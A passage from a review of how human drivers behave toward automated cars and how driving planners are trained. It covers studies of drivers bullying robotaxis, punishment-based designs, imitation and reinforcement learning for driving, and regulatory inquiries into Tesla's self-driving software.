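In one of the games, the first player can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first. Sharing gives the second player 30 fewer points and the first player 70 more, so the social value orientation formula predicts that a person will share if their angle is above about 23 degrees. The same person could easily be above that angle with a human and below it with a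 machine. A car that learned typical angles from human traffic would then overestimate how considerate drivers will be toward it.

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. The Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans, while the Japanese participants treated both alike. The researchers had predicted some exploitation of artificial agents in Japan too.

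The experiments were single games for small sums, with no risk of a crash. LMU Munich illustrates the result with a driver who would give way to a person but not to a self-driving car, although the experiments didn't test driving. People might treat a robotaxi more like another person if it has a passenger who would lose time.

### What drivers say they would do

*Social interactions between human and machine drivers* (Liu, 2022) summarizes four surveys. In the first, 495 people in China and 503 in South Korea rated how likely they were to do 11 aggressive things, such as overtaking a slow car on the wrong side. Those who imagined an automated car reported a greater intention to bully it than those who imagined a human driver. Their general attitude to automated cars explained less than 1% of the variation in this intention, so improving public opinion probably wouldn't reduce the bullying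 much.

The other surveys give a mixed picture:

- 956 people judged a video in which a car brakes suddenly in front of another. They were more lenient when the victim was automated, but only if the questions reminded them who the victim was.
- 622 people reported more anger at annoying driving by an automated car than at identical driving by a person.
- In nine everyday situations, such as following another car, people were equally courteous and patient with both.

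Liu suggests that people may treat automated cars differently only when bad driving is involved. Alternatively, respondents may not have been thinking about the type of car.

Some drivers may be more inclined than others to take advantage of automated cars. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, Ma and Zhang showed videos to 12 aggressive, 12 moderate and 12 defensive drivers and asked what they would do. Aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of an automated car than a human-driven one, while defensive drivers treated both the same. But the automated cars in the videos also drove more cautiously, for example by waiting three seconds after a light turned green, so the drivers may have been responding to that caution rather than to the cars being labeled as automated.

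### What drivers do in simulators

In *Investigating driver responses to automated vehicles in a bottleneck scenario*, Yang, Lee and Madigan (2025) tested whether drivers respond differently to an oncoming car when they believe it is automated. Forty people in a simulator approached a narrow stretch of road and decided whether to go through before the oncoming car. Before each trial, the researchers told them that the car was either automated or driven by an experimenter, but the same program drove it in the same way in both cases. Participants' decisions and ratings did not differ by what they had been told. The oncoming car's position mattered most, and people went first more often when a yielding car moved away from the center line.

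Labeling a car as automated may affect other drivers more when they know what to expect from it and are in a hurry. Ma and Zhang describe an earlier simulator study in which Trende and colleagues told drivers that automated cars drive defensively. Under time pressure, those drivers merged into smaller gaps in front of automated cars than in front of human-driven ones.

The car's own behavior has a much larger effect. In a virtual-reality experiment at Cornell, described in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), 50 New York City drivers met three kinds of automated car at intersections. One always yielded, one never did, and the third responded to the participant's actions using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues,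 2026) analyzed how the same participants drove. The table combines counts from that analysis with what the drivers reported.

| Automated car | Human driver crossed first | Drivers' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 10 of 195 (5%) | Most stress |
| Responds to the driver | 116 of 200 (58%) | Least stress, most relaxed |
| Always yields | 151 of 199 (76%) | Most hesitation |

The car that always yielded caused the most hesitation. It slowed down and then crept toward the intersection at a constant speed, and some drivers couldn't tell whether it would stop. One participant recalled stand-offs of up to 30 seconds with Waymo's robotaxis.

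Broaddus and colleagues also estimated a response map for each situation, meaning a formula that predicts the driver's acceleration from both cars' recent positions:

driver's acceleration = w_driver · (driver's positions) + w_car · (automated car's positions) + b

The positions cover three seconds and end half a second before the driver acts, to allow for reaction time. When the two cars approached from opposite directions and both turned left, drivers accelerated earlier with the always-yielding car than with the responsive or never-yielding car. In another layout, when the automated car went first, drivers braked near the always-yielding and responsive cars but accelerated as the never-yielding car cleared the intersection.

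The maps are weaker evidence than the counts. Their prediction errors were all below 1 out of a maximum of 4, but always predicting zero acceleration would also give an error of at most 1. The researchers excluded situations with too few trials and compared the maps by eye. All three kinds of car looked the same and appeared in random order, so drivers could respond to a car's motion but couldn't learn to recognize the kind that always yielded.

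### The other driver's experience

In a merging experiment at Delft, drivers could recognize the cars by color. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* proposes judging a planner by its effect on the human driver, how the driver perceives its behavior, how much effort the encounter takes, and how well the car performs. It applies this evaluation to a modified version of the planner by Sadigh and colleagues that predicts drivers' responses.

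Twenty people drove in pairs in virtual reality. Each merged, or let someone merge, 20 times with their partner and 20 times with the planner. They thought they were always meeting their partner. The researchers measured one thing in each area:

| Area | Measure | Result with the automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Safety ratings, entered with buttons on the steering wheel | Felt safe less often |
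| Perception | Questionnaire afterwards | 13 of 20 noticed that some colors drove differently |
| Effort | Time spent looking at the other car | Significantly longer |
| Ability | Collisions | 3%, compared with about 1% between humans (not significant) |

The 13 drivers who noticed also reported adapting. Five took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead, and seven became more cautious. A planner with one fixed driver model can't predict both groups accurately. These reported changes are the most direct evidence here that drivers learn how a particular car behaves, and the learning took at most 40 encounters.

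The planner's reward weights had to be retuned for this simulator, so a different tuning might have done better. The virtual cars had no mirrors, which made it harder to look at the other car. The researchers also left collisions out of the safety ratings, which probably made the automated car look safer than it was. Their framework is still useful, because collision counts and merging success alone would have made this planner look almost as good as a human. But it doesn't specify how much effort or unease is acceptable.

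### Observations on real roads

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, tested 18 people in their own cars on a quiet Dutch road. The same professional driver always drove the other car. In half of the conditions, that car had a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver kept his hands low on the wheel.

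Participants accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the supposedly automated car and left a shorter headway after overtaking it. The car drove similarly in both conditions, so the difference came mostly from what people believed about it. Positive information about the car also led them to drive closer to it.

The gap result only partly reflects driving, because participants stayed parked and lowered a hand at the last moment when they would have pulled out. The shorter headway came from real overtaking. Soni and colleagues also describe a Chinese field test with 10 drivers, in which people who believed in the technology followed an automated car more closely, sceptics kept further back and neutral drivers did not change their distance. An average over all drivers could therefore hide large changes in both directions.

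Crash records are weaker evidence that drivers exploit automated cars. Ma and Zhang cite a comparison in which 64.2% of collisions between automated and human-driven cars were rear-end collisions, compared with 28.3% of those between human-driven cars. The difference may be due to impatient human drivers or to automated cars braking unexpectedly. The figures are also shares of collisions rather than rates, so a car that rarely causes other kinds of crash will have a high share of rear-end collisions even if other drivers hit it from behind no more often than usual.

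Labeling a car as automated therefore has a small or inconsistent effect on how other drivers behave, while how the car drives has a large one, at least in simulators. None of these studies tracked the same drivers over months of encounters with automated cars on public roads, which would be the best test of whether drivers learn to push in front of them.

### Making it costly to push in

Once a driver has pulled out in front of an automated car, the car has to brake if it can. But the driver learns that pushing in works, so a car that makes the right choice in each encounter can do badly over many encounters. A planner that considers only the next few seconds ignores this effect. Game theorists call such interactions a repeated game, and a standard result is that players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish selfish behavior in later rounds.

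*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tests an automated car that punishes drivers who bully it. In an online game, a person and the automated car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and the closer one had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took. If they forced the automated car off the bridge, it punished them in the next round, and it returned to normal once they followed the right-of-way rule.

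To choose the punishment, the program solves

maximize V_car(π, M(π)), subject to V_driver(π, M(π)) ≤ θ

where π is the car's policy, M(π) is the driver's best response to it, and each V is that player's expected payoff. The car does as well as it can while holding the driver's payoff to at most θ. With θ set at 2 cents, the car goes onto the bridge first and blocks it for 18 seconds, honking. The harshest punishment would be to block the bridge forever, which would also hurt the car.

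Of 18 people who played against a car that always backed off, 16 pushed in at least once, and all 16 did it again. Of 37 who faced punishment, 31 pushed in, but 14 of those 31 stopped after one round (p = .0016). People who faced punishment were also more likely to call their own driving fair (73% compared with 32%). The horn may have contributed, since participants in earlier trials didn't understand the car's behavior without it.

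The threat worked partly because punishment was certain. In the simplified game Cooper and colleagues used for the calculation, a driver gets about 12 cents for crossing first, 10 for crossing second and 2 when punished. A driver who pushes in gains 2 cents but loses 8 to 10 if punished later, so pushing in pays unless the chance of punishment is above roughly 20% to 25%. In a city, a driver might not meet the same car again for months. A manufacturer could make punishment more likely by sharing number plates among its cars, but it would then be tracking people and penalizing them without a hearing. Punishing whichever driver came next would be unfair and wouldn't deter anyone.

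Blocking a real road for 18 seconds would also be unsafe. It would delay everyone behind the car, possibly including an ambulance, and an angry driver may try to squeeze past. The game had no other traffic, and Cooper and colleagues leave integration with a real car's safety features to future work.

The car could also easily punish the wrong person. On the bridge, the program could always determine who had priority, but drivers at real intersections often disagree about this. When Yang and colleagues at Cornell asked their 50 participants how they decide whether to yield, 46 mentioned who arrived first and only four mentioned the rule about yielding to the right. A car that enforced the legal rule would punish people who thought they were taking their turn.

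A better approach is for the car to take its turn promptly when it has priority and the gap is safe, brake if someone pulls out anyway, and leave penalties to the police. This gives other drivers fewer chances to cut in without delaying anyone on purpose. It won't stop a driver who is determined to cut in, and a car that is too assertive will attract complaints.

### Retraining on changed behavior

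Automated cars record how people respond to them, and engineers can retrain the driver model on those recordings. But the responses depend on how the car drove. In the Cornell data, the same 50 people crossed first in 5% of encounters with the never-yielding car and in 76% with the always-yielding one. A model trained on encounters with the never-yielding car would badly mispredict how people respond to the always-yielding one.

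Retraining can also reinforce the car's behavior. Suppose 10% of drivers push in front of a car that never slows early for them, and this share rises by 6 percentage points for every 10-point increase in how often the car slows early. Engineers set the car to slow early as often as its model predicts that someone will push in. If the model predicts 10%, the actual share becomes 16%. With repeated retraining, the share rises to 19.6%, then 21.8%, and eventually settles at 25%. The predictions are then accurate, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal that 15 of the 25 points result from the car slowing early.

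Drivers also respond to what they have learned from earlier encounters, so giving the model the car's current plan as an input doesn't fully solve this problem. Engineers should at least record which software version the car was running and compare how people behave before and after each update. They could learn more about the long-term effect by updating one city's cars first and comparing that city with similar ones over several months. Updating only a few cars wouldn't reveal this effect, since drivers would still expect those cars to behave like the rest of the fleet.

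Forecasts of traffic flow that assume people will drive as they do now have the same problem. *Incorporating behavioral adaptation of human drivers in predicting traffic efficiency* (Reddy, Raju and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes changes in drivers' gap acceptance in its predictions of traffic at T-intersections.

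## Imitating human driving at fleet scale

Most of the planners described so far use a reward to score and choose motions. Imitation learning instead trains a policy to reproduce recorded human actions, without first inferring a reward. It needs little more than recordings, and a company with a large fleet can collect millions of them.

### From recordings to a path

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes an early large system from Waymo, trained on about 26 million examples, equivalent to 60 days of continuous driving. Separate perception software draws the network's input, a set of overhead images covering 80 by 80 metres. The images show lanes, stop signs, traffic lights, speed limits, the planned route, other road users over the past second and the car's own positions over the past eight seconds. The network predicts ten points of a path, 0.2 seconds apart, with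 a heading and speed at each. Ordinary control software then steers and accelerates to follow this path.

Training compares the predicted path with the one the human drove. Leaving out a term for the car's outline, the loss is roughly

loss = Σ over the ten points of [ −log P(human's position) + heading error + speed error ]

where P is the probability that the network gave to the place where the human really was. Many newer networks work directly from camera images. The baseline that Waymo researchers built for Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, uses eight cameras, three seconds of the car's own motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight, and predicts the next five seconds.

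This loss has no terms for headway, courtesy or comfort. If the recorded drivers keep two seconds behind the car ahead and brake early for lights, the network learns to do the same. Its style therefore depends on who was driving. Suppose 70% of the recordings behind the slow truck come from cautious drivers, who overtake 23% of the time, and 30% from hurried ones, who overtake 86% of the time. Overtaking then appears in 42% of the recordings, so a network that always follows the most probable path will always wait. If the hurried drivers' share rose above 43%, the network would always overtake, even though nobody chose that behavior.

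A network that outputs a single path and minimizes squared error learns the average of the recorded paths, which can straddle the lane line if some drivers overtook and others stayed behind. Bansal and colleagues avoid this by predicting probabilities over positions, and other networks generate several complete paths. But Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such models still mostly produce the driving style most common in the recordings.

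### Why small errors grow

The easiest way to test a network is to compare its predicted path with the human driver's at each recorded moment. This is an open-loop test because, unlike in a closed-loop test, the network's mistakes don't affect its later inputs.

Suppose a network steers 2 cm too far left every half second, and that its offset from the lane center changes like this:

next offset = a × current offset + 2 cm

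Here a is the share of an offset that remains after half a second. A human corrects offsets, so a might be 0.8. But if the recorded drivers were always at the center, the recordings contain no corrections, and the network could learn any value of a without changing its open-loop score.

| a | Open-loop error | Offset after 5 s | After 10 s | After 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 cm | 9 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
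| 1.0 | 2 cm | 20 cm | 40 cm | 60 cm |
| 1.1 | 2 cm | 32 cm | 115 cm | 329 cm |

All three networks get the same score on recorded data. The first drives well indefinitely, while the third leaves a normal lane after about nine seconds.

Bansal and colleagues found that plain imitation had smaller errors than their final model on 10,000 recorded examples, but the final model drove far better in closed-loop tests. When they started the car off-center on the approach to a curve, plain imitation did not recover in any of 20 trials.

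To fix this, the researchers added examples of recovery. They took a recorded path, shifted its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back. They gave these examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve. With these examples, the car recovered in half of the 20 trials, those that began at lower speeds. It recovered in all 20 once the researchers also penalized collisions and leaving the road, and put less weight on imitation.

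### Copying the wrong cue

A network can also predict a human's action from something that didn't cause it, a problem researchers call causal confusion. In recordings, a car that is already slowing near a stop sign nearly always keeps slowing. Bansal and colleagues warn that a network given the car's past motion may learn to stop only when the car is already slowing.

An open-loop test would barely show the problem. If a stop takes four seconds and the network makes a prediction every 0.2 seconds, the human has already begun to brake in 19 of the 20 predictions, so the network could be right 95% of the time by continuing to brake. On the road it would run the stop sign, because nothing would make it start braking. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, since the shortcut works in those too.

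Bansal and colleagues removed the past positions from half of the training examples, which forced the network to use other information. They then ran 20 simulated scenes with and without the stop sign, and the final model behaved correctly in all of them. They ran the same test with other vehicles. This is good evidence that the model responds to stop signs and other vehicles, but a network may still rely on false cues that nobody has thought to remove.

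### Dangers that recordings rarely contain

Xu and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for rare and challenging scenes. Their automatic search flagged about 0.1% of the distance, and human reviewers kept only 30% of that, or about 0.03% of the total. A network can therefore fail in all such scenes and still have a low average error. If its path is wrong by 5 metres in 0.03% of examples, the average error rises by 1.5 millimetres.

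The usual loss also does not distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of emergency braking. If the human stopped 1 metre behind the car in front, stopping 2 metres further forward would cause a crash and stopping 2 metres further back would be harmless, but both have the same squared error.

Waymo researchers addressed both problems by adding reinforcement learning. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used recordings from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and trained a policy to maximize

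expected total reward + λ × average log P(human's action)

The reward contains only penalties for coming within about a metre of another road user or the road's edge. The second term is ordinary imitation, weighted by λ. Imitation largely determines the driving where there are many recordings, and the reward does in unfamiliar situations.

The table shows how often each policy collided or left the road in ten-second simulated scenes. All four trained on the most difficult tenth of a set of recordings. In closed-loop imitation, the policy practiced in the simulator and was rewarded for driving like the recorded humans.

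| Training | Hardest 1% of scenes | All scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The headline result is that the combined method had 38% fewer failures than closed-loop imitation in the hardest scenes. Across all scenes, closed-loop imitation did slightly better, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. The combined method also covered less distance, which may have helped it avoid failures. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of that distance with little loss of safety.

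The policy trained without imitation swerved and accelerated abruptly. In one scene it slowed down in an intersection and another car hit it from behind. The simple reward doesn't account for such behavior, so most of the combined policy's style must have come from the human recordings.

The other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and couldn't react. In 15 of the 40 combined-policy failures examined, a replayed road user hit the car after it had departed from the recording, compared with 6 of 40 for closed-loop imitation. Real drivers would probably have braked in some of these cases, so the test may understate the combined policy's advantage.

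### Choosing the drivers and the clips

The simplest way to change an imitated driving style is to change the recordings used for training. Lu and colleagues selected recordings by difficulty. They trained a classifier on about 86,000 human-labeled clips to predict in which scenes Waymo's own planner would have a collision or near miss. Training a planner with plain imitation on the 400,000 most difficult clips, instead of 6.4 million ordinary ones, reduced its failure rate from 9.74% to 5.79% in the hardest scenes and from 4.35% to 3.64% overall. Training on only the hardest 40,000 clips raised the overall failure rate to 6.85%.

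Li and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, selected clips by driving style. They first tried labeling style by hand, but this was too slow, so they sorted takeovers into six categories, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", to work out which kinds of scene reveal a preference. Automatic rules found the moment in each scene when the driver's speed or direction changed, and people checked a random sample. This produced 4,489 clips of aggressive driving, including drivers using the oncoming lane to pass a slower vehicle.

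This is a sensible use of takeovers because thousands of them together can show where style matters, even though each one is ambiguous. But the clips only show how people drive, and people may want to be driven differently.

### What the raters rewarded

Human ratings can cover motions that no driver made. For a rare scene in Xu and colleagues' dataset, an existing model generates up to 64 possible five-second paths. Software reduces them to about a dozen, and a rater picks three, at least one of which must be a good choice. The raters are trained labelers who see the map, the camera images and what the other road users went on to do. Xu and colleagues don't say how many raters there were.

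Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Under these basic rules, an unsafe path can score the same as one that brakes unnecessarily and is inefficient, although raters may deduct more when a path has several faults.

To score a network, the benchmark compares its path with the three rated ones after three and five seconds. A path close enough to a rated one gets that path's full score, and beyond that limit the score falls by a factor of ten for each further multiple of the limit. At speeds above 40 km/h, the limits after five seconds are 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres along the road. If the best path scored 10 and the network's is 9 metres too far along, the score at that moment is

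10 × 0.1^(9/7.2 − 1) ≈ 5.6

The final score is the average of the scores at the two moments, with a minimum of 4, so a right turn still gets 4 points when every rated path turns left.

These limits make the score a better test of the chosen maneuver than of style. A car could average 4 km/h faster or slower than the top-rated path and still get the maximum score. Participants in Delmas and colleagues' scenarios wanted an automated car to drive about 3 km/h slower than they would, a difference this score would not detect.

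Ratings capture something that distance from the human's path misses. Among 19 systems submitted to the benchmark, the two measures were only mildly correlated, and one system with some of the smallest distance errors had one of the lower rater scores. Developers can also use the rater score as a reward in further training. Poutine, a system trained this way, scored 7.99, while AutoVLA, which used distance from the human's path as its reward, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the reward. That is plausible, but the two systems also had different training data, and a third system scored 7.74 without reinforcement learning.

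### Preference fine-tuning

Li and colleagues used their aggressive clips to fine-tune a network that had already learned ordinary driving. For each clip, the network generates eight paths. Training raises the probability of paths that are closer than average to the aggressive driver's path and lowers the probability of the others, while a second term keeps the network near its original behavior. Despite the paper's title, the reward in this step is only a distance from a recorded path, and the human feedback is in the choice of clips.

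Five professional annotators who regularly label driving style then compared pairs of paths without knowing which model had produced them. The researchers had picked 199 clips in which the original network was clearly not aggressive enough. The annotators judged the fine-tuned network at least as close to the requested style as the original in 75% of comparisons, against 65% for a version that continued imitation training on the same clips. The 75% includes ties, and the original was closer in the remaining quarter. No passengers took part in the evaluation.

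Fine-tuning also affected ordinary driving. On normal clips, the fine-tuned network's average path came 13% closer to the human's, but the best of its sampled paths was 59% further away. Its paths had become less varied, which could matter if the car needs an unusual maneuver.

*DriveDPO* uses no human raters at all. Its network gives a probability to each of 8,192 candidate paths, and a simulator scores them with a formula that multiplies terms for avoiding collisions and staying on the road by an average of progress, time-to-collision and comfort. Shang and colleagues first train the network on a mixture of this score and closeness to the human's path. They then build preference pairs. The preferred path, a, does best on the mixture. The rejected path, b, is the one closest to the human's among those that the simulator scores as unsafe. The loss, known as direct preference optimization,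 is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(a)/P₀(a)) − log(P(b)/P₀(b)) ] )

where P₀ is the network before this step, β sets how strongly the pairs count, and σ is the noisily rational formula for two options. The loss falls as the network makes a more likely and b less likely than before. Choosing b this way teaches the network about paths that look human but aren't safe, which ordinary imitation penalizes least.

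| Training | Simulator score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Human paths only | 82.5 |
| Simulator rules only | 87.2 |
| Both | 88.8 |
| Both, then preference pairs | 90.0 |
| Human driver, for comparison | 94.8 |

The version trained only on rules made more progress than the version trained on rules and human examples, but it left smaller safety margins, and Shang and colleagues describe its driving as aggressive. The human examples evidently added some caution that the rules didn't capture.

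The table overstates the benefit for driving because the test uses the same formula as the training, and the recorded traffic doesn't react. On the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, the final system completed 30.6% of routes successfully, compared with 30.0% for an existing system, TCP. The final system scored 26.8 for comfort, well below the 46.0 of another system, VAD.

### Learning to drive without human examples

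In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Apple researchers trained a driving policy without any human driving data. Copies of the policy drive all the vehicles in a simulator called Gigaflow and learn by reinforcement learning with a very simple reward. As the policy improves, so does the surrounding traffic, so the practice gets harder without anyone designing new scenes. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) adds that self-play produces many dangerous encounters that hardly ever appear in human recordings.

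After 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, the Gigaflow policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* reports that the policy also achieved the best results to date on three independent benchmarks (CARLA, nuPlan and one based on Waymo's recordings), beating systems developed specifically for each. The cars varied in how closely they kept to traffic laws, but this variety in style came from settings rather than differences between human drivers.

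This is strong evidence that a policy can learn the basic skills of driving without imitation, but much weaker evidence that it could share a road with people. In self-play, copies of a policy can converge on conventions that humans don't follow. In the merge example, they could settle on either of the two equilibria. If they learn that the merging car always goes first, they will never collide with each other, but they may hit a human who expects them to wait. *SPACeR* (2025) objects more generally that policies trained this way may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

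Its remedy is to reward the policy for driving behavior to which a large model of human traffic assigns high probability. An earlier method, HR-PPO, uses a small amount of recorded driving to keep the policy close to human behavior, and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) also combines self-play with human data. The human data could then serve mainly to teach conventions, which would take far fewer recordings than teaching a policy to drive from scratch. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that imitation ties the policy to what people happened to do in the recordings. It also points out that Gigaflow used only synthetic maps and gave all its vehicles the same basic dynamics.

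Later work has started to fill some of these gaps. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, each with its own dynamics and rewards, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* trains from images instead of a list of objects. But Apple's Gigaflow result may be hard to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce it with other software, as a step toward driving in the Estonian city of Tartu, but its models did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

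### More recordings and larger networks

Developers with large fleets expect imitation to improve with scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo reports that both open-loop and closed-loop results improve. As training computation increases, the best network size grows 1.5 times as fast as the best amount of data. If computation is proportional to network size times data, the best use of 100 times as much computation should be a network about 16 times as large, trained on about 6 times as much data. A company with more recordings may therefore gain little if it can't also train and run a larger network. Waymo found that a small network can partly make up for its size by generating many paths and grouping similar ones, but beyond a certain point a larger network is more efficient.

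Li Auto's figures suggest that the gains from more training data can be modest. When Li and colleagues increased the training data from 810,000 to 6 million samples, the average error fell by 4.5%, and the error at the end of the path hardly changed. These are open-loop errors for a single network design, so closed-loop driving could have improved by more or less. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers a much wider range, from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving, and also tests the networks in closed loop.

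Which recordings a developer adds also matters. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones. This agrees with the work of Lu and colleagues, who got better results with a sixteenth as many clips.

### What developers have disclosed

Waymo and Li Auto have published many details of their training methods, but these papers don't show which methods are in the cars that customers use. Bansal and colleagues tested their network in control of a real car, and said it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning. Lu and colleagues' results come from simulation, and Li and colleagues' from recorded clips. Outsiders can't easily check either set of results, because the training data are internal. Xu and colleagues' dataset is more open, since Waymo released the recordings and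 some of the ratings. None of this is evidence about Tesla, Wayve, or Chinese developers other than Li Auto, whose training methods could be quite different.

Xu and colleagues say that their recordings mix manual and automated driving, so a network that imitates the recordings is copying Waymo's earlier software as well as human drivers.

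## Whether human driving is the right target

A network that perfectly imitated recordings of human driving would drive as people do, including speeding and rolling through stop signs. An engineer might want that, or might prefer a network that drives in a way people approve of, drives like a careful and competent person, or follows the rules strictly and reacts faster than any human.

These targets differ even on a simple road. Suppose children are leaving a school beside a road where the limit stays at 50 km/h and most traffic travels at 57.

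| Target | Open stretch | Outside the school | Best argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human driving | 57 km/h | A little under 57 | Other drivers know what to expect |
| Driving people approve of | Depends whom one asks | Depends whom one asks | The people affected get what they want |
| Careful and competent driver | About 50 | Perhaps 30 | Courts already hold people to this standard |
| Strict rules, fast reactions | 50 | 50 | The rules are public, and a machine is never in a hurry |

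### Predictability and rear-end crashes

Drivers predict what other cars will do from long experience of how people drive. If an automated car stops where no person would, the driver behind may run into it, even though the automated car broke no rule.

An automated car's fast reactions can make this worse. Suppose a human driver follows one second behind an automated car, both at 50 km/h, and takes 1.2 seconds to react before braking at 7 m/s². If the automated car brakes at 4 m/s², the human stops with about 7 metres to spare. If it brakes at 7 m/s² for a plastic bag, which a human in its place would probably have driven over, the driver behind needs nearly 3 metres more to avoid a collision.

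Ma and Zhang cite older figures that seem to support this worry, with rear-end collisions making up 64.2% of crashes involving automated cars and 28.3% of crashes without them. But the total number of crashes matters too. Waymo claims its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). If that reduction applied to all collisions and the old shares still held, Waymo's cars would have about 59% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than human drivers (0.642 × 0.18 / 0.283 ≈ 0.41). This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different years and kinds of crash.

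Recent crash counts don't settle whether human driving is the right target. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes recorded in California by November 19, 2026. That share mostly reflects how many of the automated vehicles are Waymo's, and the counts don't show who hit whom.

Unexpected braking is still worth reducing. But a car can brake the way people expect without speeding the way they do, so predictability is a reason to copy only some human habits.

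### Violations, alleged and established

Tesla once deliberately copied the human habit of rolling through stop signs. In early 2022 it recalled nearly 54,000 cars whose software could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph when it detected nobody nearby. Tesla said it knew of no crashes and disabled the feature with a software update. Rolling stops are illegal, though many people would call them harmless in these conditions, and they are safe only if the car has detected everyone nearby.

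A larger inquiry concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened the inquiry, PE25012, in October 2025. Its opening summary, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.9 million cars and lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

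NHTSA investigators identified incidents in which FSD's commands made the car break traffic law. They also identified six manufacturer crash reports in which a car with FSD engaged entered an intersection against a red light and crashed; four of these crashes involved injuries. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

Much of the rest is allegation. Eighteen complaints and a media report allege that cars ran red lights, failed to stay stopped at them or displayed the wrong signal. Another 18 complaints, two crash reports and two media reports allege that cars entered or tried to enter lanes in the wrong direction. By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, and *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), its letter to Tesla, still referred to an "alleged defect". NHTSA (2026) later gave Tesla until April 13, 2026 to answer one of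 its questions, and does not appear to have announced a conclusion since.

These violations don't look much like habits copied from human drivers. People often roll through stop signs, but they rarely wait at a red light and then drive off before it changes, as at least some of these cars apparently did. It seems more likely that the cars misread the signal or learned the wrong cue. The inquiry is therefore serious for Tesla but weak evidence against using human driving as a target.

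The "Mad Max" profile is closer to a question of style. Tesla has said it offers "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the Hurry profile, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reports that in October 2025 NHTSA said it was gathering information from Tesla and that the human driver remained fully responsible for obeying traffic law. This request was not a finding, and neither of the PE25012 documents mentions the profile or speeding.

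In October 2026 NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petition concerns an estimated 1,000 vehicles, with no reported crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate, and UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* gives the deadline as about January 21, 2027. Even if the videos show speeding, the car might have missed a sign or failed to recognize that the zone was active. The speeding would be a habit copied from human drivers only if the car was keeping up with traffic.

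### Whose approval counts

Aiming for driving that people approve of would avoid copying habits they have but don't endorse. For example, participants in several of the comfort studies preferred a gentler drive than their own. But approval depends on who gives it. A customer who selects the Mad Max setting presumably likes how the car drives, but that choice doesn't reflect the views of the cyclists it passes.

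Polling everyone affected wouldn't fully solve this. Suppose 300 drivers a day each save 20 seconds by speeding through a village of 40 people. The drivers would outvote the villagers, who bear most of the risk.

People's ratings also reflect only what they notice. A passenger may enjoy a smooth overtake without realizing that it left less than a second to spare. Ratings are therefore good evidence of comfort and of whether a maneuver seems rude, but much weaker evidence of rare dangers.

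### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo seems to have moved somewhat from strict caution toward human driving. Excessive caution causes problems because other drivers learn to push in front of a car that always yields. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* cites earlier reports that Waymo had made its software more aggressive so the cars would drive confidently, and suggests that this may have led to rasher behavior. The article gives no measurements, so the change itself is hard to judge.

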